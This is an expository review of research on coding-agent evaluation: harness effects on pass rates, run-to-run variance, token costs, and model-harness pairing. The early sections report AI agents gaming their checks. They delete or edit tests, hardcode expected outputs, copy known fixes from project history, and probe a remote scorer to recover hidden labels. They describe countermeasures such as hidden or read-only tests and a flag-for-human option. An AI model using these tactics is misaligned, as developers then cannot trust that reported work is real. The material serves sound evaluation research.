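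A harness can avoid relying on the model's report by running tests itself, but then it matters who controls the tests. For example, the failing test for `parse_size` expects "1.5 GB" to give 1.5 billion. The agent can repair the function, but it can also delete the test, change the expected value, or make the function return 1.5 billion for that exact input. If the real repair is hard, these shortcuts take fewer steps. Training may also favor them, because developers often reward coding models for passing tests, and a shortcut gets the same reward as a real solution.

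Keeping the tests outside the agent's environment rules out the first two shortcuts. The third works whenever the agent knows what the test expects, so some tests also have to stay hidden.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents take such shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking. They altered the tests in existing benchmark tasks to contradict the task description, for instance by changing one expected value, and told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone. An honest agent can't pass, so every pass counts as cheating.

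GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks that had been made impossible to complete honestly by changing one value. When the tests also contradicted each other, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. On short programming problems made impossible in the same way as the first set, by changing one value, GPT-5's rate was only 2.9%. One should expect much lower rates in ordinary work, because these tasks left no honest way to succeed.

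Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of this loss. It worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but it can't stop an agent from writing code that recognizes particular tests. Letting agents submit repeatedly, with feedback about failed tests, raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also gave them more chances to find a shortcut, and the cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%.

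Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks. *Section 4a*, a reader's notes on an Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports cheating rates of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 37.5% and 20.0%, respectively.

*SpecBench* (2026) uses solvable tasks and measures the gap between an agent's score on visible tests and its score on held-out tests that combine several features:

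Δ = *s*<sub>visible</sub> − *s*<sub>held-out</sub>

Every model tested in *SpecBench* could pass nearly all the visible tests on every task, but scores on held-out tests were lower. This gap grew with task complexity and was larger for weaker models. *SpecBench* calls it the reward hacking gap, but an honest agent that overlooks how two features interact would also produce one. The visible tests are misleading in both cases, so the distinction matters less when deciding whether the work is finished.

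### When the answer is within reach

Even if the harness protects the tests, an agent can pass them by finding and copying the finished solution. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use bugs that someone has already fixed, and the fix is often public.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain had a model audit 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor blocked access to the project's history and most of the internet, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, dropped from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

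Retrieved solutions accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's score (63% of 87.1), but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer look them up. So it could apparently solve most of those tasks itself and copied the answers because they were available.

Liu and Han found the same behavior in early evaluations with internet access, and discarded those evaluations. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 attempts, but Claude models did so in only 4 of 445. The Claude rate differs greatly from Jain's result for Opus 4.8, so the rate evidently depends on more than who developed the model. Instructions are one likely factor, since Jain reports that attempts to cheat became more common when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Karpathy's *autoresearch* gives agents the same instruction, so a rule against stopping too early may encourage false success.

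Blocking access to answers doesn't stop models from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models hard tasks in an environment that did not contain the answers, and nearly all of the models still looked for them, mostly on the hardest tasks.

### A score outside the sandbox

Anthropic's automated researchers did game their score, even though the scoring program was out of their reach. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

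PGR = (trained model − weak model) / (model trained on correct labels − weak model)

In five days, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days with existing methods. The correct test labels were not in the agents' sandbox, and an agent could only send its predictions to a remote program, which returned a score.

Each score reveals something about the labels. If an agent changes one prediction out of *N* and resubmits, accuracy rises by 1/*N* if the new answer is right and falls by 1/*N* if it is wrong. The agents worked this out and used it to get the labels of the five examples they were least sure of. In other cases, they trained with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. On a coding dataset, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which solved the problem without any of the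 training methods under study.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under more practical limits, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

Wen and colleagues tried two of the discovered methods on datasets not used in the search. The best one still worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics. A third method produced no measurable improvement in a production model. The researchers recommend testing such methods on new datasets. For a coding agent, the equivalent is a final set of tests that it has never received feedback from.

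### When the tests are wrong

A strict outside check also rejects correct work if its tests are faulty. Liu and Han left out eight SWE-bench Verified tasks because their tests call a public web service and hang without internet access. Tests for two more tasks timed out in most settings. The agent's own checks can also reject correct work. In one of Zarzycki's examples, Qwen3-Coder changed the Valkey database while working in two harnesses. Both changes passed the benchmark's tests, although local checks had failed. If the harnesses had required those checks to pass, the agent would have had to keep working on a finished repair.

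Faulty tests may lead agents to cheat. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents and found that they wrote the expected test results directly into their code on 0% to 2.1% of clear problems, but on 22% to 44% of problems whose tests rejected some solutions that fit the description.

How far to trust a check depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let *s* be the share of attempts that really complete the task, *a* the chance that correct work passes the check, and *g* the chance that incomplete or wrong work passes. Then

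P(correct | passed) = *sa* / [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*g*]

P(correct | rejected) = *s*(1 − *a*) / [*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *g*)]

The next table assumes that *a* is 95% and *g* is 10%.

| Attempts that complete the task | Passed work that is correct | Rejected work that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 1% |
| 70% | 96% | 11% |
| 97% | over 99% | 64% |

On hard tasks, the main danger is that incorrect work passes the tests. Cheating would make this worse because it is more common on hard tasks. When an agent nearly always succeeds, most rejections come from errors in the tests. Sending such an agent back to work after every rejection would waste steps and push it toward a shortcut.

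One remedy is to give the agent another way to end the attempt. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a human when they found an error in it. On the tasks with contradictory tests, this option lowered the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, and it caused a fairly small loss in performance on the original tasks. The option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

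## How much the harness changes the pass rate

Many people who build or rank coding agents believe that the harness matters as much as the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, defend a strong version of this view. They argue that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the choice of harness often changes the score more than the choice of model does. The argument needs four premises:

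1. One model gets widely different scores in different harnesses.
2. The harnesses cause the difference.
3. The difference holds for other models too.
4. It is about as large as the difference between models.

### One model, different scores

Zhang and colleagues' main example is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standardized harness.

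Two larger experiments from 2026 also found wide gaps. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose harnesses on the same 350 software issues, drawn from eight groups of programming languages. It evaluated each harness with each of three models, three times. The table shows average pass rates in percent.

| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
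|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1 | 62.8 | 81.7 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2 | 60.9 | 79.8 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7 | 58.3 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1 | 56.8 | 76.5 |
| nanobot | 68.7 | 52.5 | 79.6 |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| GenericAgent | 62.9 | 38.5 | 71.5 |

The gap in pass rate between the best and worst harness is 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 with both GLM and DeepSeek. GenericAgent comes last with all three models, and Meta-Harness is an automatically modified version of it. Without these two harnesses, the gap shrinks to 10.3 points with Qwen, 4.4 with GLM and 5.6 with DeepSeek.

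*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses on realistic work tasks, such as cleaning sales data, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. For nine of the ten models, the average score on 274 tasks varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across harnesses. For Qwen3.8-27B it varied by 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. In some attempts Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. In others it reached the right decisions but never wrote the required files.

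Liu and Han quote spreads of 27.4 points for Claw-SWE-Bench and 23.8 points for Harness-Bench. These figures come from earlier versions of the two papers.

The gaps between harnesses also depend on how strictly a benchmark scores. GLM-5.3's average scores in Codex and OpenCode were less than two points apart, but it fully completed 22.3% of tasks in Codex and 35.8% in OpenCode. Coding benchmarks usually give no partial credit, so they may magnify small differences in how thoroughly an agent finishes its work.

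Pass rates often differ by five to ten points between harnesses. Gaps of 20 points or more mostly involve a harness that works badly, either in general or with the particular model.

### What counts as a harness effect

A score depends on more than the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, separates the variation in benchmark scores into four parts. As a formula, the score of model *m* in harness *h* at evaluation *r* is

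*B<sub>mhr</sub>* = *μ* + *a<sub>m</sub>* + *b<sub>h</sub>* + *c<sub>mh</sub>* + *e<sub>mhr</sub>*

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a<sub>m</sub>* is how much better or worse than average the model is, and *b<sub>h</sub>* is the same for the harness. The pairing effect, *c<sub>mh</sub>*, is how much better or worse this model does in this harness than those three terms predict. The last term, *e<sub>mhr</sub>*, is random variation between repeats of the evaluation.

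The popular argument is about *b<sub>h</sub>*, the harness's general effect, but a comparison of two harnesses with one model can't separate it from the pairing effect. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.8 points across the seven harnesses, Goose averaged 62.5 across the ten models, and the overall average was 65.0. If only the general effects of model and harness counted, Qwen in Goose would have scored 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 = 50.3. It scored 25.9, so the pairing accounts for 24.4 of the 39.1 points by which it fell below the overall average.

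The way researchers connect a harness to a benchmark can also change the score. Zheng and colleagues tested OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 and two different adapters, the software that links a harness to the benchmark. The minimal adapter had the model write out its changes as a patch, and 69.1% of the patches were so badly formatted that the benchmark could not apply them. The pass rate was 19.3%. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the adapter extracted the changes, and the pass rate rose to 71.2%. (The earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%.)

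Of the patches that the benchmark could apply, about 62% solved the task with the minimal adapter and 72% with the full one. Most of the 52-point gap therefore came from formatting rather than the model's ability to fix bugs. The adapter is software around the model, so this can be called a harness effect, but it is no reason to prefer one harness over another. It does show that a harness can score badly because it wasn't connected properly. METR found a milder case in its own tests, where the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

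Test conditions also affect the pass rate. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their test environments still contained the project's later history, including the official fix. When they removed that history, Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate in OpenClaw fell by 8.0 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5.0. The 8.0-point drop is nearly as large as the 9.5-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. Zhang and colleagues class that gap as observational evidence from a public leaderboard, where two entries may not have had the same access to answers, time limits or budget. The comparison therefore can't establish that the harness caused the gap, although it may well have.

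### How much is chance

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary across repeated runs of the same setup. They ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two sampling settings ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which in theory makes the model give the same reply every time.

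Small differences early in an attempt can decide the outcome. In one task from the Django project, two attempts by Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens. One then searched a single file for the relevant code, put its change in the wrong place, and failed. The other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

Many published comparisons of harnesses evaluate each agent only once. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 evaluations of each agent, a two-point improvement takes about nine, and a five-point improvement takes two.

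Their data also contain a difference between harnesses that chance can't explain. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, a minimal harness, but only 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. At temperature 0, allowing five tries per task raised the success rate in R2E-Gym by 24.9 points, to about 60%, so the model could solve many of these tasks there too, but much less reliably. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers trained in R2E-Gym, scored three points higher there than in nano-agent.

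When two harnesses attempt the same tasks, only the tasks with different outcomes help to show which is better. McNemar's exact test treats each of these as a coin toss between the harnesses. Suppose the outcomes differ on six of 45 tasks. If all six favor the same harness, the probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance is

*p* = 2 × (1/2)<sup>6</sup> = 0.03

If five favor one harness and one favors the other, it is

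*p* = 2 × (1 + 6) / 2<sup>6</sup> = 0.22

A lead of six tasks, or 13 points, is only just significant at the usual 5% level, and a lead of four tasks, or 9 points, is far from significant. If the results differ on only five tasks, *p* = 0.06 even when all five favor the same side.

### Comparing a harness swap with a repeat evaluation

Liu and Han's study of October 2026 is the most direct test of whether changing the harness affects the pass rate more than repeating the same evaluation does. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, without internet access, and repeated at least one evaluation for every model. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved, with commas separating repeat evaluations.

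| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19, 20 | 17, 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

(Two evaluations of Qwen3.8-27B are missing one or two tasks because of technical faults.)

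Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, solved 36 to 38 tasks in each of the three harnesses. Each harness came first with at least two of the seven models, counting a tie. The harnesses' average pass rates across the models were within 1.5 points of one another, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse. Repeating the evaluation changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did swapping the harness. Swapping the model changed 26%. The agents' edits followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means two attempts changed exactly the same files, attempts scored 0.80 in the same harness, 0.79 in different harnesses, and 0.74 with different models.

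These percentages are easy to overinterpret. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* and *q<sub>i</sub>* be a model's chances of solving task *i* in two harnesses. The outcomes of one attempt in each differ with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *q<sub>i</sub>*) + *q<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). Two attempts in the same harness differ, averaged over the two harnesses, with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) + *q<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *q<sub>i</sub>*). A little algebra shows that the harness swap adds

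(*p<sub>i</sub>* − *q<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>

If one harness raised the chance of solving every task by five percentage points, the share of outcomes changed by swapping harnesses would be only 0.25 percentage points higher than the share changed by rerunning the same harness, which is too small a difference to notice. If it instead took 5% of the tasks from never solved to always solved, the difference would be 5 percentage points. Equal shares of changed outcomes are therefore good evidence that swapping these harnesses rarely makes an impossible task easy, but weak evidence against a small advantage on many tasks.

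Small differences in pass rate are easier to detect on a larger set of tasks. Liu and Han ran four of the models on the other 447 usable tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code's pass rate was 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Code sends the most text with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends the least, so Claude Code's extra instructions and tools added almost nothing to the pass rate on average. In eight of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses running the same model, the 90% interval was entirely within five points of zero.

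On 391 of these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode. Claude Code's lead isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, although a real advantage of a point or two is quite possible. The model also left few tasks unsolved in any harness, so a better harness could raise the pass rate only slightly.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's results show that a single evaluation can be misleading. In the first evaluation on the larger set, the model's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a gap that would have been significant by itself. Over both evaluations, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

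Liu and Han's results also draw on tasks outside SWE-bench. They tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each harness on 400 spreadsheet tasks, and the 90% intervals ruled out differences of more than two points between harnesses. On 150 data analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one evaluation and last in the next.

### The exceptions

With some models, pass rates differed between harnesses by more than chance can easily explain. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses, probably partly because of the cut-off replies described earlier. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23.

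The 14-point lead is the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks, and the largest of many differences is usually partly luck. With HY4-Preview, there was a five-task gap between harnesses in the first evaluations, but all three solved 24 tasks in the second. OpenCode's lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, appeared both times, with 27 tasks against 21 and then 27 against 20. That lead is probably real for those tasks, though the same pairing led by less than two points on the larger set.

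These exceptions support the claim that a harness can change the pass rate, but not the claim that one harness is better in general, since OpenCode had both the largest deficit and the largest lead.

### Does a harness advantage carry over to other models?

Zarzycki's November 2026 comparison of small models contains the clearest reversals. It tests four models with five harnesses on 413 SWE-bench-Live issues, and the table shows how many each combination solved.

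| Model | Codex | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | DeepSeek harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 61 | 67 | 63 | 102 | 101 |
| Nemotron-Nano-3-30B | 14 | 14 | 89 | 79 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 66 | 20 | 2 | 59 | 40 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 66 | 57 | 94 | 49 | 61 |

On the 411 issues with usable results for both models, Nemotron solved 88 and Qwen 62 in mini-SWE-agent, but Qwen solved 101 and Nemotron 79 in SWE-agent, so a leaderboard's ranking of the two would depend on which harness it used. The lowest score was gpt-oss's two issues in mini-SWE-agent, because that harness requires a shell command in the visible reply and gpt-oss sometimes produced only reasoning. Zarzycki still found statistical evidence that the pairing of model and harness affects results after leaving out the three combinations with severe problems of this sort.

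Two harnesses can also solve similar numbers of issues but not the same ones. Qwen solved 100 issues in the DeepSeek harness and 101 in SWE-agent, but only 63 were the same, so the outcome differed on 75 issues, or 18% of the total. However, Zarzycki tested each combination only once, and the issues an agent solves also vary between runs in the same harness. When Liu and Han repeated a run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in mini-SWE-agent on their larger task set, 13% of outcomes changed. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but chance could account for most of the 75. Liu and Han also found no sign that a task solved by only one harness would be solved by that same harness alone in a repeat. Of the 12 tasks on which two harnesses disagreed both times, five were solved by the same harness twice and seven by a different harness each time.

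There is better evidence that some harnesses do worse than others with most models. GenericAgent came last with all three models in Claw-SWE-Bench, and Nanobot came last with six of the ten in Harness-Bench. Zhang and colleagues cite Holistic Agent Leaderboard results in which a general-purpose harness scored 34 points below SWE-agent on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

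A reliably best harness is harder to find. Hermes Agent led with all three models in Claw-SWE-Bench, and was 1.9 points ahead of OpenClaw each time. But on the general tasks in Harness-Bench, it led with only one of ten models, and six of the seven harnesses led with at least one. Avoiding a poor harness therefore seems more important than finding the best one.

### Commercial harnesses against simple ones

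Companies put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR (2026) tested whether these harnesses do much better than simple ones, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It measured the time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes in half of its attempts.

METR normally tests Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple ReAct loop and GPT-5 in Triframe, a harness that has the model generate and rate several possible actions before each step. To estimate the uncertainty, METR recomputed the time horizons many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, so the two were nearly tied. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may be slightly better for GPT-5, but the difference isn't significant.

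METR tested the same model and commercial harness as Zhang and colleagues' main example, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but found no advantage comparable to the 9.5 points they reported on SWE-bench Pro. The two studies used different tasks and may have compared Claude Code with different harnesses. METR's estimates may also be too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage. Still, they make it hard to claim that Claude Code generally gives Claude Opus 4.5 a large boost.

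METR's setup may have put the commercial harnesses at a disadvantage. Developers mostly use them interactively, while METR's agents worked alone. At the end of many attempts, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more work if the user wanted it, although there was no user. METR also describes its connections to the two harnesses as rough. But when METR quadrupled Claude Code's token budget to 32 million, the result barely changed.

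Newer versions of a commercial harness don't necessarily help either. Claude Opus 5 solved 34 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks with the September 2025 release of Claude Code, and 35 or 36 with a release from a year later. Liu and Han also cite an analysis of 35 consecutive releases of one harness that found no significant gain with a fixed model, although token use nearly doubled.

### Harness against model

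Whether the harness matters as much as the model depends heavily on which models are compared. Harness-Bench allows a rough test because it pairs each of its models with each of its harnesses. Zhang and colleagues' method splits the variance of the scores into parts due to the models' averages, the harnesses' averages, and a remainder. Applied to the published averages for the 274 general tasks, it gives these shares.

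| Scores included | Model | Harness | Pairing and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| The same eight models, without Nanobot | 44% | 5% | 51% |

The model affects the pass rate far more than the harness does when the comparison includes Gemma, which scored about ten points below the stronger models. Among the eight closely matched models, the harness matters almost as much as the model, but most of its effect comes from one harness, Nanobot. The other six harnesses differ very little in average pass rate.

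Pairing effects and chance can't be separated here because Yao and colleagues tested each combination once. For the eight models in all seven harnesses, the remainder amounts to a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The median standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' repeat evaluations was 1.5, so chance could account for much of it. (The two benchmarks score tasks differently, so this is only a rough guide.)

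Zhang and colleagues say their thesis would be false if the model caused more variance than the harness on long tasks with comparable models. They count pairing effects equally on both sides, so the test only requires comparing the model and harness columns. The thesis fails this test narrowly when all seven harnesses are included and clearly when Nanobot is excluded. This result doesn't decisively refute the thesis, because agents in Harness-Bench made only about 16 model calls per task, and Zhang and colleagues may have longer tasks in mind. They also support the thesis with a controlled experiment of their own.

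Their argument depends heavily on the restriction to comparable models. If two models had identical average scores, the model's share of the variance would be zero and even a negligible harness effect would "matter more", so the thesis can be true even when harness effects are small. It is also of limited use to someone choosing an agent, who can usually pick a stronger model as well as a different harness. In Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 11 more of the 45 tasks than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in every harness, while DeepSeek solved about seven more in its best harness than in its worst.

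Scores on another benchmark also varied more with the model than with the harness. According to Liu and Han, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) found a spread of 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and 16.8 points across 12 models in the same harness. These figures come mostly from single evaluations, and a range tends to grow with the number of things compared, so the gap between the two spreads is probably somewhat exaggerated.

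Zhang and colleagues' practical advice still holds despite these objections. A benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing the harness, because a harness that suits a model badly can lower its score by tens of points, and the choice of harness can reverse close rankings.

### What the harness does to the cost

Harnesses that solve about the same number of tasks can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report the most extreme figures. They tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. They divided the total tokens used, including those from failed attempts, by the number of tasks solved.

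| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: pass rate | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: pass rate | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode appears to use about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in how tokens were counted may be part of the reason, and these differences probably explain most of the gap. With Qwen, Goose's figure works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of the 18 steps in an average attempt. That is implausibly low for a harness that has to send instructions, tool descriptions and the growing record of the attempt at every step. Goose's count may have left out the text it sent repeatedly. In Harness-Bench, OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens per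 task as Goose, averaging 331,000 to Goose's 249,000.

Liu and Han calculated the cost of each attempt from the tokens it used, with one price list per model. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Over two evaluations, GLM solved 41 tasks in Claude Code at 4.28 yuan per solved task, and 36 in OpenCode at 1.36 yuan. The difference of five tasks out of 90 could easily be due to chance.

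They trace the differences in cost to three sources:

- The preamble, meaning the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends with every step. It is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.
- What the harness keeps in the record. Claude Code, for example, also seems to keep the model's reasoning.
- The number of steps the model takes.

If the preamble has *P* tokens and each step adds *g* tokens to the record, then *n* steps need a total input of roughly

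*nP* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

In long attempts, the number of steps affects token use most. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took 104 steps on average and added 1,308 tokens per step, while mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and added 1,037. The formula gives about 8.7 million input tokens for Claude Code and 10.3 million for mini-SWE-agent. The harness with the smallest preamble therefore used the most tokens, which matches what Liu and Han measured.

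The cost of this repetition depends on the price of cached input. DeepSeek charged about 3% of its normal input price for cached input, and GLM's developer charged about 29%. A long record is therefore relatively much cheaper with DeepSeek, but swapping the two price lists didn't change which harness was cheapest.

A more expensive harness doesn't reliably produce better results. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Harness-Bench, Nanobot cost 2.97 times as much as OpenClaw and fully completed fewer tasks (24.8% against 31.0%). But sometimes the cheaper harness is worse. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Claw-SWE-Bench, GenericAgent cost $12 for all 350 tasks and Hermes Agent cost $36, but Hermes solved about 36 more tasks. Most users would probably pay the extra 67 cents for each additional task solved.

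## Which models and tasks gain from an elaborate harness

On bug fixes, elaborate and minimal harnesses solve about the same number of tasks on average, but an average can hide gains in some cases and losses in others. One popular idea is that an elaborate harness compensates for a weak model, with planning tools, reminders and checks that make up for what the model can't do by itself. If so, these additions will lose value as models improve, and developers will eventually be able to discard most of the harness. A rival idea is that an elaborate harness mainly helps strong models, since weak ones can't make good use of a dozen tools and several helper agents. In that case, developers should keep adding to it.

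### Fixing bugs

Public leaderboard results suggest that stronger models gain less from an elaborate harness. Hu and colleagues, who tested context compression on ProgramBench, compared SWE-bench Verified entries that used the same model in different harnesses. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, and SWE-agent scored 9.6 points higher. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, these leads shrank to 5.5 and 4.1 points.

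The researchers also ran their own controlled experiment, published in September 2026. They tested five Qwen models, from Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.7-Max, and five DeepSeek models, from R1 to V4-Pro, each in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The tasks were 300 from SWE-bench Pro, 70 from ProgramBench and all 54 from GitTaskBench, where an agent has to use an existing software project to complete a practical task.

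On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode barely helped R1, helped V3 and V3.1 more, and made almost no difference to V4-Pro. V4-Pro solved 34.3% of the tasks in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two tasks.

OpenCode's lead with Qwen fell from 18 tasks to 8. Hu and colleagues report no repeat evaluations, but Liu and Han's figure of 13% changed outcomes allows a rough estimate of the effect of chance. It implies a standard error of about √(0.13 × 300), or 6 tasks, for each lead and about 9 for the drop between them. The 18-task lead is therefore probably real, while the drop could be luck. The drop is more believable because the lead narrowed gradually over the five models and the leaderboard shows the same pattern.

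*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) is consistent with the idea that harnesses matter little for bug fixes by recent models. It tested GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling on 642 tasks in three harnesses and found that the harness mainly affected how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, which adds tools for reading, searching and editing. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness.

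DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed two thirds of its SWE-bench Pro tasks in both harnesses, so it had plenty of room to improve, but OpenCode's extra features didn't prevent the failures that remained. A ceiling therefore doesn't explain the vanishing advantage, as it might for the models that now solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified.

### Building whole programs

Results on the other two benchmarks support the second idea. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, OpenCode's advantage began earlier, with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. A single task there changes the score by almost two points, so exactly where the advantage began is uncertain.

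Hu and colleagues think the difference comes from the tasks. Fixing a bug follows a fairly standard routine and usually changes a few functions, whereas a ProgramBench task can require tens of thousands of lines of new code. They also suspect that developers have trained recent models on tasks like those in SWE-bench, so the models already follow the routine that a harness would otherwise supply.

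A simple formula can accommodate both ideas. Let *b* be the share of tasks that a model solves in a minimal harness, *m* the share of its failures that a more elaborate harness could prevent, and *u* how often the model actually uses the added features well. Then

gain = (1 − *b*) × *m* × *u*

As models improve, they leave fewer tasks unsolved (1 − *b* falls) and use the harness's features better (*u* rises), so the gain can be largest for models of middling ability. Suppose *m* is 20%. A model that solves 20% of tasks and uses the features well a quarter of the time gains 4 percentage points. One that solves 50% and uses them well 90% of the time gains 9, and one that solves 95% and always uses them well gains 1. On a task as hard as ProgramBench, even the strongest models in the experiment were still in the range where the gain grows as models improve.

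*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that mid-strength models gain the most. In its experiment, a second model read the records of past attempts and wrote "skills", short guides that the agent could load during later tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, these raised the pass rate by 4.4 points for Qwen3-32B, 19.3 for Qwen3-235B and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3-32B loaded the skills only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models, and was worse at following them over a long attempt.

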